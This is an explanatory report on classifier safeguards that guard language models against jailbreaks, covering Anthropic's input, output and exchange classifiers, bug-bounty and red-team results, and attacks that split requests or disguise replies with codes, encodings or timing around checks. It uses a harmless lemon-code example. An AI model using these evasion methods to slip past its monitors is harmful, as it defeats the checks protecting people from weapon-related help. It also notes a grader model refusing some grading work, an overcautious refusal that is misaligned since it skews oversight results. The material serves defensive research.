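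The filter stops a reply as soon as any score crosses the threshold, and that decision can't be reversed. Whether a reply is stopped therefore depends on its highest score so far, the running maximum. To make training match this, Sharma and colleagues replaced the current score, pₜ, in the loss with the maximum of p₁, p₂, …, pₜ during the later part of training.

In the harmless reply "The word is secret", the ordinary scores at the four positions add 0.05, 0.22, 0.80 and 0.04 to the loss, or about 1.11 in total. With the running maximum, the last position counts as 0.55 instead of 0.04, so it adds 0.80 to the loss and the total rises to about 1.87. If the reply went on for another hundred tokens, the early mistake would add 0.80 at each of them. Training with the running maximum therefore discourages high scores until there is good evidence, and Sharma and colleagues found that it improved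 performance.

It has a drawback at the start of training. Only the position with the highest score tells the classifier how to change, so learning can become unstable. The researchers got round this by mixing the two:

**pₜ = (1 − ω) × (score at t) + ω × (highest score up to t)**

The weight ω starts at 0, when every position contributes, and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training.

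Streaming also made the output classifier somewhat less accurate. In Sharma and colleagues' comparison, a classifier that predicts "harmful" or "not harmful" as its next token did better than one with a value head. They used next-token prediction for the input classifier, which receives the complete prompt, but chose a value head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler.

Other researchers have tried to give unfinished text better labels. The dataset behind *From Judgment to Interference* marks harm token by token in 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies, which shows where the harm begins but takes far more annotation. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) avoids this with a system called StreamGuard. To label a fragment, a language model continues it in several ways, and the label reflects how harmful the continuations are expected to be. This gives a direct estimate of the risk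 of a fragment like "The word is", whereas Sharma and colleagues' method has to learn that risk from many whole replies. StreamGuard scored 81.9 out of 100 on F1, which accounts for both missed harm and false alarms, while a comparable version of Qwen3Guard scored 80.4. That gain is small given the extra work of generating the continuations.

An output classifier can correctly flag a reply but stop it only after the user has seen harmful information. Sharma and colleagues tested for this in 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts. If the classifier's score crossed the threshold, they cut the reply off at the first token where it did. A language model then judged whether the visible text revealed harmful information, and found that it did in 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts.

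### How the researchers decided that an attack had worked

To count successful jailbreaks, someone has to decide which replies would help a person do harm. Sharma and colleagues had language models judge this using a rubric, a checklist of the points a useful answer contains.

If the question were a harmless one, such as how to bake a lemon cake, a helpful-only model would answer it five times. Another model would list the key points of each answer by topic, such as the oven temperature, the ratio of butter to flour, and when to add the zest, then merge the five lists into one rubric with, say, 12 topics. A single answer typically covers about two-thirds of the topics, which here would be 8. In the bug bounty, a reply counted as a success if it covered at least half of that average, or 4 topics in this example. The automated tests were stricter on the defence and counted a reply as a success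 if it covered a quarter of the average, with a minimum of two topics.

If a reply is in code, the grader first uses the prompt to decode it into plain English, so it can recognise "the blue box" as a lemon. Without this step, the tests would have counted successful disguises as failures.

A checklist doesn't measure whether the cake would rise. A long, rambling reply may mention four topics without helping a baker much, and some participants in the bug bounty scored well this way. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading. For the automated tests, the researchers added a final check in which a language model looks at the rubric score and decides whether the reply really answers the question.

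The graders' own safety training could also interfere with grading. In a public demonstration in February 2025, one team found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic used Claude to grade the submissions and found that it had refused to grade about 1% of them, and 10% on one question. Regrading would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions, too few to affect the overall findings.

### The bug bounty

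Before the demonstration, Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It ran on the HackerOne platform for two months. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants and estimates that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and the classifiers stopped them at least three times. The best estimate of their combined effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. This estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

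The participants' goal was to find one jailbreak that would get answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could also resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when Sharma and colleagues accepted answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's reply. Nine reports contained more than six. When answers needed as much detail as the unguarded model's, no report had more than five, and the most successful participant had six across all their reports. Only four reports had an answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest, so a different set of ten could have made the system look stronger or weaker.

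The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the prize was for a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap. A fuller version of Sharma and colleagues' chain-of-steps model gives a rough idea of how much such a gap matters. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. They also suppose, based on the best participant, that an attacker facing the classifiers gets detailed answers to 60% of questions and half the detail on the rest. The attacker's chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

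| Steps in the project | Chance of success without classifiers | Chance of success with classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 7% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% |

Even a 7% chance of success would be alarming if the attacker's goal were a weapon. Willison's objection is therefore strongest when an attacker needs only a few steps to cause serious harm.

The prototype also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it in that form.

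One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The researchers found that the output classifier had flagged the replies, but an error in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, enough for several sentences of harmful text. Improving the classifier would not have fixed this error, and testing only the classifier's scores would have missed it.

### What each layer contributed

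The researchers used a random 10% of the prompts from the red teaming to find out how much each safeguard was doing. They ran the same prompts against different versions of the system and counted a reply as a success if it had half the detail of an unguarded one:

- no safety training: about 16%
- refusal training: about 14%
- refusal training and an input classifier: 2%
- refusal training and both classifiers: 0.5%

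Oddly, only 16% of attacks worked on a model with no safety training. This is probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards that the answers no longer contained what the rubric required.

The input classifier accounts for most of the improvement, and the output classifier stops three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier misses. The output classifier isn't necessarily weaker, since it was applied only to those remaining attacks. Sharma and colleagues give no figure for the output classifier alone, but it might have stopped many of the attacks that the input classifier caught.

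### The chemical-weapons test

The fall from 86% to 4.4% comes from a different experiment, with newer classifiers and different attacks. Software combined known jailbreak techniques to produce about 10,000 prompts, all aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. Only this test excluded attacks that fail on an unguarded model, which explains much of why refusal training looks so much worse here.

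| | Red-team sample | Chemical-weapons test |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the attacks | People in the red-teaming programme | Software combining known techniques |
| Attacks that fail on an unguarded model | Kept | Discarded |
| Detail needed for a success | Half of an average unguarded reply | A quarter, and at least two topics |
| Success against refusal training alone | About 14% | 86% |
| Success against refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 4.4% |

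The 4.4% comes from grading complete replies, so it leaves out cases where the classifier stopped a reply too late. Judging by the check on unfinished replies, counting those would add about one percentage point. No single technique got answers to all ten questions.

Sharma and colleagues compared the trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a judge. Even with 32 worked examples in its prompt, Sonnet was less robust than classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it cost more to run. The trained classifiers increased the computation needed to run the service by 23.7%.

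The researchers tested the classifiers on 5,681 attacks that used techniques missing from the training data. The output classifiers did better on these than on the familiar attacks. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. A prompt unlike anything in the training data can still lead to an ordinary reply, and an output classifier reads only the reply. Some of the new techniques also made the guarded model write worse, and its clumsy replies may have looked more suspicious.

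## What does it miss when the harmful word is never written?

Sharma and colleagues' output classifiers read only the reply. This helped against unfamiliar attacks, because a strange prompt can still lead to an ordinary harmful reply, but it becomes a weakness when the meaning of the reply depends on the prompt.

Suppose a guest and the model have agreed that "the blue box" means lemon, and the model later replies, "Take the blue box." The same words also turn up in ordinary chats about board games, recycling and moving house. If there are 10,000 of those chats for each coded one, a given "Take the blue box" has a 1 in 10,001 chance, or about 0.01%, of leaking the secret.

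A classifier that reads only the reply gets the same text in all 10,001 chats, so it has to give them all the same score and flag either all of them or none. Flagging them all catches one leak and produces 10,000 false positives, which makes sense only if one leak does more harm than ruining 10,000 harmless chats. Flagging some at random doesn't help, because it flags leaks and harmless replies at the same rate.

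A larger model or more training examples can't fix this, because even a perfect classifier that sees only the reply would score "Take the blue box" at about 0.0001, the fraction of such replies that are harmful. The missing information is in the prompts, which contain the agreement in one chat and ordinary talk about boxes in the rest.

The ratio of 10,000 to 1 suits a short, common phrase. A longer reply usually contains more evidence of its real meaning, because a code replaces only some of the words. "Squeeze the blue box over the fish and grate its peel into the batter" uses the same code, but the sentence describes a lemon, and people rarely write that about a box. If the sentence appears in 50 coded chats for each ordinary one, the ideal score is 50/51, or 98%. Technical instructions tend to be long and full of quantities and steps, so changing one name in them may not hide much. The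 problem is worst when the reply is short, or when the code changes nearly everything that would reveal the meaning.

### Disguises that a classifier can learn to read

"The sour yellow fruit" refers to a lemon whatever the prompt said. So do the German word "Zitrone" and the word "lemon" in a common encoding, a standard way of writing text in other characters. A classifier can in principle work out all three from the reply alone, and Cunningham and colleagues note that this is true of many disguises. Training can therefore cover them, for instance through augmentation.

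Anthropic ran a public demonstration in February 2025 in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to defeat the first-generation classifiers. Some encoded text and innocent substitutes for dangerous words got past them, and these were among the most successful strategies.

Classifiers may miss this kind of harm partly because they are often smaller than the models they guard. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode some disguised text that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. A larger model might therefore write a reply that a classifier built from a Haiku model can't decode. The classifier could still flag the reply for looking strange, but then it would also flag replies to people who enjoy puzzles or are learning about codes.

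Switching to another language hides a harmful request less reliably than it once did. Earlier research found that models were more likely to answer harmful requests in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Javanese. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million replies in ten languages from 61 model configurations, each a model with particular settings. They found that 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages. Those 22 include all 16 Grok configurations and all four from DeepSeek, so they represent fewer than 22 separate models. GPT models often still did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The study measured the models' own refusals rather than output classifiers, so a provider would have to test its classifiers separately in each language.

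### Why blocking exact copies isn't enough

Privacy researchers have found a similar problem with much simpler filters, which block any output that copies the training text word for word. These filters are used because language models memorise some of their training text and may repeat it, including personal information and copyrighted work.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offered a filter of this kind, which withheld suggestions that matched public code for about 150 characters. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found that Copilot would still reproduce a famous function with its variables renamed. The code worked the same way but no longer matched the original closely enough for the filter to stop it.

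GitHub hadn't published the details of its filter, so the researchers built a stricter one, called MemFree, and tried it on open models. Before the model writes each token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens on a stored list taken from the training text. If it would, the model has to choose a different token, so it can't copy any run on the list.

The models still produced near-copies without being asked to. They misspelled a word, changed the spacing or wrote "&" for "and", then continued the memorised text. This happens because MemFree may change only about one token in ten. If it blocks the model's most likely next token, the second most likely is often a trivial variation. A filter that blocked only the exact sentence "The word is lemon" might let through "The word is Lemon".

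Counting near-copies makes memorisation look much more common. Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many memorised passages when they included close matches, although they warn that their similarity measure makes mistakes in both directions. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculated how likely a model is to reproduce the rest of a passage from its training text when given the start. From the open model OLMo 2 32B, they could extract 1.42% of Wikipedia passages exactly and 2.57% when they allowed small differences. In some of their tests, checking only for exact copies would suggest that a passage was safe, because the probability of an exact copy was zero, even though the probability of a near-copy was above 0.85.

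A longer list of forbidden strings wouldn't solve the problem. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ from it in at most two tokens, given a vocabulary of 32,000. Most are nonsense that no model would write, but somebody would still have to work out which ones mattered. Ippolito and colleagues expect that anticipating every possible style will become harder as models improve.

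A defence can instead try to recognise the meaning, but then its designers have to decide how much similarity is too much. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained models to memorise five novels, including *Dracula*, and compared three defences meant to stop the models from copying or closely retelling a scene while still letting them answer short factual questions about the book. A probe did best against retelling, with only 1 answer in 200 too close to the original, but it did this by refusing 84% of the questions about scenes before the model had written anything. The researchers still consider it an open challenge to stop retellings without refusing so broadly.

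Anyone who has the original can recognise a near-copy. But a reply that says "the blue box" contains nothing to compare with a lemon, so no measure of similarity would help.

### Stopping the code before the reply

Anthropic relied on its first-generation input classifier to stop private codes at the prompt. Sharma and colleagues also trained it to block other requests for replies that nobody could understand without the prompt. In the party game, it would block "From now on, call the secret word the blue box" before the model wrote anything. If the input classifier caught every such agreement, the output classifier would only have to judge replies that it could interpret without the prompt.

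This also stops harmless codes, such as the ones people invent for games and surprise parties. The more serious problem is that the input classifier has to recognise the agreement or the harmful request in the prompt.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported two weaknesses in this arrangement. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a request into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them through a longer text, and the guarded model puts them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its reply, for instance by using harmless names or metaphors for dangerous things.

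Splitting the request weakens the input classifier because the whole request doesn't appear in one place. Someone who inspects the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle of a lemon one at a time finds some yellow, some green and a lot of white tablecloth. They would have to put the puzzle together to recognise the lemon. The input classifier likewise has to piece the request together, which is some of the same work the guarded model does, before the guarded model has written anything that might help.

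Cunningham and colleagues found that such requests often became detectable once the model began to reply. As it put the pieces together, it often wrote text that resembled the codes the input classifier had been trained to block. But the input classifier had already run by then. The output classifier was still running, but it had no access to the prompt, so it could miss the meaning of a disguised reply.

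The two attacks work well together because splitting hides the request from the input classifier and disguising the reply hides the answer from the output classifier. Anthropic attributes part of the weakness to judging the prompt and the reply separately when the attack depends on a link between them, and it introduced the exchange classifier in response.

An input classifier also has to judge a chat without knowing how the model will answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested 6,000 prompts on seven open models. In the source datasets, 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 509 (8.5%) got a harmful reply from at least one model, and just 18 got one from all seven. A classifier that blocked every malicious prompt would mostly block prompts that the models already handled safely.

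The researchers then tested five classifiers with and without the replies. Their score combined precision (the share of flagged chats that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful chats that are flagged). A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.036 on this data. The best classifier scored 0.885 when it read the prompt and reply, but only 0.052 when it read the prompt alone.

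That comparison understates how much a classifier can learn from a prompt alone, because the researchers trained the classifier on prompts with replies and then withheld the replies in the test. The other four classifiers, trained the same way, scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on prompts alone and between 0.65 and 0.71 with the replies. A classifier trained only on prompts might do better, but it still couldn't determine from a prompt which of seven models will refuse the request.

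### What a disguise does to the answer

Disguising a request or a reply can make the guarded model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right without any disguise, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that split the question and disguised the answer.

The lower score is close to guessing. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing gets about 25%. Suppose that Opus either knows the answer or picks an option at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, its score is k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (score − 0.25)/0.75:

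| | Score | Estimated share of answers known |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 74.2% | 66% |
| Less costly attack | 49% | 32% |
| More costly attack | 32.3% | 10% |

By this rough estimate, one attack cut the model's ability on the test by about 85%, and the other cut it by about half.

Such losses compound over a long project. For ten independent answers, each as likely to be right as an answer on this test, the chance of getting all ten right would be about 5% without a disguise, 0.08% with the attack that lowers accuracy less, and 0.001% with the one that lowers it more.

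Cunningham and colleagues were more worried by the difference between the two attacks. If one lowers the model's score by 17 percentage points less than the other, attackers can probably find a third that lowers it even less. Two attacks are not much evidence for this, but they show that the loss depends on the method. Neither attack used a disguise that can only be decoded with the prompt, so the scores don't measure the effect of a private code such as "the blue box". Renaming one thing in an otherwise ordinary sentence might lower a model's score very little.

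In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) had also found large losses in earlier research. They trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as maths, so that they could check the answers after a jailbreak. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

Stronger models lose much less performance when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which disguised both the prompt and the reply, on five sets of science questions. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 7.7%. Weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode the question.

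Performance fell more on questions that require reasoning than on questions that require recall. The average loss across all models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires knowledge. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on an agentic task. A disguise may therefore hinder a long technical project even if it barely affects a single factual answer.

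The 7.7% average also includes many jailbreaks that Anthropic's classifiers stop. When Zhu and colleagues tested the jailbreaks against the latest deployed classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts, most of the jailbreaks nearly always failed. Some complex disguises got past it more than half the time, but they lowered the model's score by about a third. For disguised text, there was still a trade-off between avoiding the classifier and getting a good answer.

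That trade-off isn't universal. One automated attack, which left the question undisguised, got past the classifier at least 92% of the time and lowered the models' scores by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release. Their results cover only Claude models, and they measured the losses on harmless questions. But Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.6, and if the trend continues, a disguise will lower those models' scores even less.

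## Does it help to read the prompt and the reply together?

In the party game, a guest writes that "the blue box" means lemon, and the model later replies, "Take the blue box." An exchange classifier can read both messages. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier first scores the guest's message alone, as an input classifier would. If the chat goes ahead, it gives a new score each time the guarded model writes another batch of tokens. It bases each new score on the prompt and everything the model has written so far, so it can match the phrase in the reply to the agreement in the prompt.

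Processing the whole chat again for every batch would take a lot of computation, so the classifier saves its results for the earlier text (prompt caching) and processes only the new tokens.

Developers differ on how often to score a reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with one component that scores the prompt and another that scores every token of the reply. *SentGuard* (2026) argues for checking after each sentence instead, so that the guard judges fewer fragments. In its design, the user sees only sentences that have passed, and the model writes the next sentence while the guard checks the previous one.

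A classifier often needs only part of the reply. Mishra and colleagues gave five trained classifiers the prompt and the first 30% of each reply, and they scored about 85–95% as high as they did with the full reply. But those were ordinary replies, and someone who knew when the checks ran could ask for a long harmless introduction so that the harmful part came after a check.

### What the prompt adds to the lemon calculation

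A classifier that reads only the reply can't do much with "Take the blue box", because 10,000 ordinary chats contain the phrase for each coded one. Suppose that every coded chat also contains an agreement that the blue box means lemon, while only one ordinary chat in a million does. Of the 10,000 ordinary chats, an average of 0.01 contain both the phrase and the agreement. The odds that a chat with both is coded are therefore 1 to 0.01, or 100 to 1:

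**1/10,000 × 1/0.000001 = 100**

The ideal score rises from 0.01% to 99%, and the provider can block the reply without ruining thousands of chats about recycling.

An input classifier could have caught an agreement this plain before the model replied. The exchange classifier helps more when the prompt and the reply are each only slightly suspicious. Suppose one chat in about 10,000 gives the secret away, and a vague remark in the prompt multiplies the odds of a leak by 1,000, as does a vague phrase in the reply. Either clue alone gives odds of 1 to 10, or about 9%, so separate classifiers would let the chat through. If the two clues are independent, a classifier that combines them would calculate odds of 100 to 1, or about 99%.

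All of this assumes that the classifier recognises the agreement. If it overlooks half of them, it misses half of the leaks.

### Anthropic's red-team comparison

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether reading the prompt and the reply together works against people trying to defeat it. They paid red-teamers to look for universal jailbreaks that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

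The red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. At the earlier rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, so the rate roughly halved, although with counts this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic says the change cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half, but that figure covers only these broad attacks, not every harmful answer that got through.

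Red-teamers used four of the 13 vulnerabilities to get all eight answers with half the detail of the unguarded model's. They estimated that these vulnerabilities took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier achieved the same result, and it took 100 hours.

The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so the exchange classifier didn't get this result by blocking more harmless chats. In its first week on real traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries, compared with 0.073% for the separate classifiers.

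However, the separate classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4, so some of the improvement could have come from Opus 4 refusing more attacks itself. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier research found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. Refusal training made little difference in the first generation's red-team sample, which supports their view. But Opus 4 is a newer model, so we can't tell from that sample how much its own refusals contributed.

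The researchers also used a larger model for the exchange classifier, building it from Claude 3.5 Haiku, than for the old output classifier. The exchange classifier was therefore more capable and had access to the prompt, and the red-team counts can't be used to separate the effects of these two changes.

### The same classifier with and without the prompt

A cleaner test keeps the classifier the same and changes only what it reads. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's Llama Guard 3 in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, using harmful prompts that had received harmful replies. With the prompt available, the guard classified the prompt as harmful but the reply as safe in 16% of cases. When it classified the reply without the prompt, this rose to 26%.

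Including the prompt also caused mistakes. When a model had answered harmful prompts safely, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 4% of the replies if it read the prompt too, and 1% if it read only the reply. Tasawong and colleagues suspect that it was judging these replies partly by their prompts. In most of their examples, the harm was evident from the text of the reply, so the test is weak evidence about coded language, where the prompt should help most.

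*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested 24 scenarios in which a normally harmless action becomes harmful after the situation changes. A pattern-matching filter and Llama Guard 4, which received only the action, caught none of them. A language model that also received a description of the situation caught all 24 and raised no false alarms on the harmless versions. The first result is unsurprising, because the scenarios were built so that the action alone doesn't reveal the harm. The more useful result is that a language model could use the description of the situation, at least when that description was short and clear.

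### A classifier can read both and judge only one

Giving a classifier the reply doesn't guarantee that it will use it. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe a guard that reads the prompt and scores each token of the reply. They tested an early version on 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. In the party game, a pair might look like this:

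- **Prompt:** "Tell me about the secret word."
- **Safe reply:** "It's a good word, and I can't say more than that."
- **Leaking reply:** "It's a good word, and it's lemon."

Each pair contained a harmful reply and a safe reply to the same prompt. The guard correctly flagged only the harmful reply in just 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply, which should sometimes have happened if its errors came from misreading the replies. Lenin and colleagues concluded that it based its decisions on the prompt. When it did flag a harmful reply, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

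The training data rewarded this shortcut. Nearly 98% of the harmful replies in it were harmful from the first token, so the guard rarely had to track how a reply developed. A guard that relies on this shortcut is little more than an input classifier, and splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces should defeat it in the same way.

Lenin and colleagues first tried relabelling about 19,000 borderline replies as safe. This halved the false positive rate but made the guard miss many more harmful replies, apparently because it had learned to treat whole topics as safe. They then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new replies, pairing every safe reply with a harmful one that answered the same prompt in similar words. The same language model wrote both replies in each pair, so that the guard couldn't tell them apart by writing style. About half of the harmful replies began harmlessly.

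The released guard averages the weights of the original and the retrained copy. Its F1 score on six public tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and it produced 38% fewer false positives. But averaging undid some of the effect of retraining. In an earlier round of training, the retrained copy alone caught 72.6% of harm that began partway through a reply, while the average caught 47.6%. The average may have scored better overall because the public tests contain few such replies. Lenin and colleagues instead attribute its better score to the retrained copy separating safe and harmful text less cleanly.

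At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues found that their ordinary input classifiers already worked well as exchange classifiers without special training. Not every prompt filter does. Mishra and colleagues tested five guards before any retraining. The two designed to read replies improved considerably when given the replies. WildGuard's score, for example, rose from 0.04 to 0.62 out of 1. The other three guards barely improved.

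### How a cascade made it affordable

The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the separate classifiers, because a model the size of Haiku now had to process every reply. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation with a cascade. A small exchange classifier checks all traffic, and a larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, checks only what the small one flags. They set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red teaming, and used the large one to clear the false positives.

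The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the small one costs 1 unit per chat and the large one costs 3, the bill for 1,000 chats is:

- small classifier: 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 units
- large classifier: 100 × 3 = 300 units
- total: 1,300 units

Running the large classifier on everything would take 3,000 units, so the cascade uses 43% as much. The small classifier accounts for 1,000 of the cascade's 1,300 units, so passing fewer chats to the large one could cut the total by at most 23%. To save much more, the provider needs a first stage that uses fewer units, and Anthropic's next version used a probe for that stage.

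The full system needed 5.4 times less computation than the original exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade. The new large classifier used a newer model and more efficient software, and it already needed three times less computation when it ran alone. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The simple sum above gives 2.3, so either the real system did computation that the sum omits or the published figures are rough.

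| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 |

The second classifier can't catch an attack that the first one misses. If the first forwards 95 of 100 attacks and the second would recognise 90 of the 100, the cascade catches between 85 and 90, depending on how many attacks both miss.

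The red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade at almost exactly the same rate as in the single exchange classifier, but they found them faster, in 33 hours on average. No attack in the bounty programme got all eight answers in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, although experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks.

Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. The samples and the larger reward probably helped the red-teamers, which would make the cascade look weaker than it was. The new questions could have made it look weaker or stronger.

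### When the chat is very long

A whole exchange is harder to classify when it runs to thousands of words. A user might agree on a code with the model, discuss catering for an hour, and then ask for an answer in that code. The agreement is still in the classifier's input, but it is one sentence in a very long text.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested whether 15 versions of existing guard models caught them. On average, the guards caught 76% of the harmful passages when the whole text was about 250 words long, but only 25% at about 32,000 words. The drop varied widely between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard fell from 86% to almost zero.

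Length alone explains only part of this. When Chen and colleagues filled the text with copies of the harmful passage instead of Wikipedia articles, detection fell much less, from 85% to 68%. The main problem was that harmless text diluted the harmful passage. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weigh different parts of a text, and in the six guards the researchers examined, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five as the harmless text grew.

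One of Chen and colleagues' remedies is to cut the text into chunks and check each separately. This improved the six guards' results by 22% on average when combined with settings chosen for the length of the text. But chunking works best when the harmful passage fits inside one chunk. If the agreement about the blue box is in the first chunk and "Take the blue box" is in the tenth, chunking removes the connection that the exchange classifier was built to find. Their other remedy keeps the text whole and increases the weight that certain parts of the guard give to suspicious passages, but it improved results by only 13%.

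Extra text can change a classifier's verdict even when the text is harmless. Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, and *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a guard reads those documents along with the prompt and reply. The reply stayed the same and the documents were harmless, but five guards changed their verdicts in 8.4% of cases on average. People checked 150 of the changes and judged that 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. Adding a single document was enough to cause most of the effect. A provider therefore can't assume that more context always helps, and has to choose which text the classifier needs.

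### When the key is somewhere else

An exchange classifier can match a code to its key only if the provider gives it the text that contains the key. The guarded model must have processed the key to use the code, but the key may have come from a file or a saved memory of an earlier chat. If a guest sets up the code on Monday and the app retrieves it from memory on Tuesday, a classifier that reads only Tuesday's chat has to judge "Take the blue box" without the key. *Magnet* (2026) describes the same limit for harmful projects spread over several chats, where a detector that judges each chat separately flags none of them.

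The provider could also pass saved memories and files to the classifier. That would restore the missing key, but the longer text would bring back the problem of dilution.

Sometimes understanding a reply depends on knowledge that nobody wrote down. Only the family would know that "It's what Gran always put in her tea" refers to lemon. Public allusions can be nearly as obscure to a classifier that has little information about the place or community they come from.

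Tasawong and colleagues scored guard models from 0 to 100 on how well they recognised harmful replies. On general topics, the average score was 5.7 points lower in Southeast Asian languages than in English. When the harm depended on Southeast Asian norms and taboos, the score dropped by about 21 points, even for text in English. Some of that drop may reflect the difficulty of labelling the examples, since local annotators disagreed more about cultural topics. Guard models did much better on prompts that only mentioned local festivals or landmarks and were otherwise clear.

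Telling a model to consider local norms made little difference unless its training had already covered them. With that instruction, a model trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text gained 3.2 points on replies in the region's languages, while Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o each gained less than one.

Hate speech that avoids slurs is similarly hard to classify. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested whether guard models rank implied hate above harmless text that resembles it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In English, the best guard scored 0.87 and human annotators scored 0.99. In their weakest languages, all three guards scored 0.54. The guards had the complete text in every case but lacked the knowledge to interpret it.

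## Can the model's internal activity show what the text hides?

To use a code, the guarded model must have processed the text that explains it, even if the exchange classifier never receives that text. The model also needs the code's meaning to say anything useful. If "the blue box" means a lemon, then to explain how to grate the blue box into a cake, the model must draw on what it has learned about lemons, such as that the yellow peel has the flavour and the white part underneath is bitter.

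One hypothesis is that even when a disguise hides a reply's meaning from readers, the model's activations must still carry that meaning, so a probe could find it there. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimal standard for safeguards, gives a similar reason why activation monitors can be harder to bypass than text filters.

A model can sometimes produce coded text without representing its meaning. If a guest types a coded sentence and asks for it back, the model can copy it without decoding it, but then the guest learns nothing new. A more serious objection is that the meaning may also be present when nothing is wrong. In the party game, the model has the secret word in its instructions from the start, so its activations may carry information about lemons even while it writes "No more hints until after the cake." A useful probe has to detect when the model is giving the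 word away, not just when it is processing it.

### How a probe turns activations into a score

A language model processes each token in a series of stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. Cunningham and colleagues join the lists from all the layers into one, aₜ, for the token at position t. Their linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b:

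**zₜ = w · aₜ + b**

**pₜ = 1/(1 + e^(−zₜ))**

The second formula turns the raw score zₜ into a probability, as it did for the first-generation output classifier. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the guarded model unchanged.

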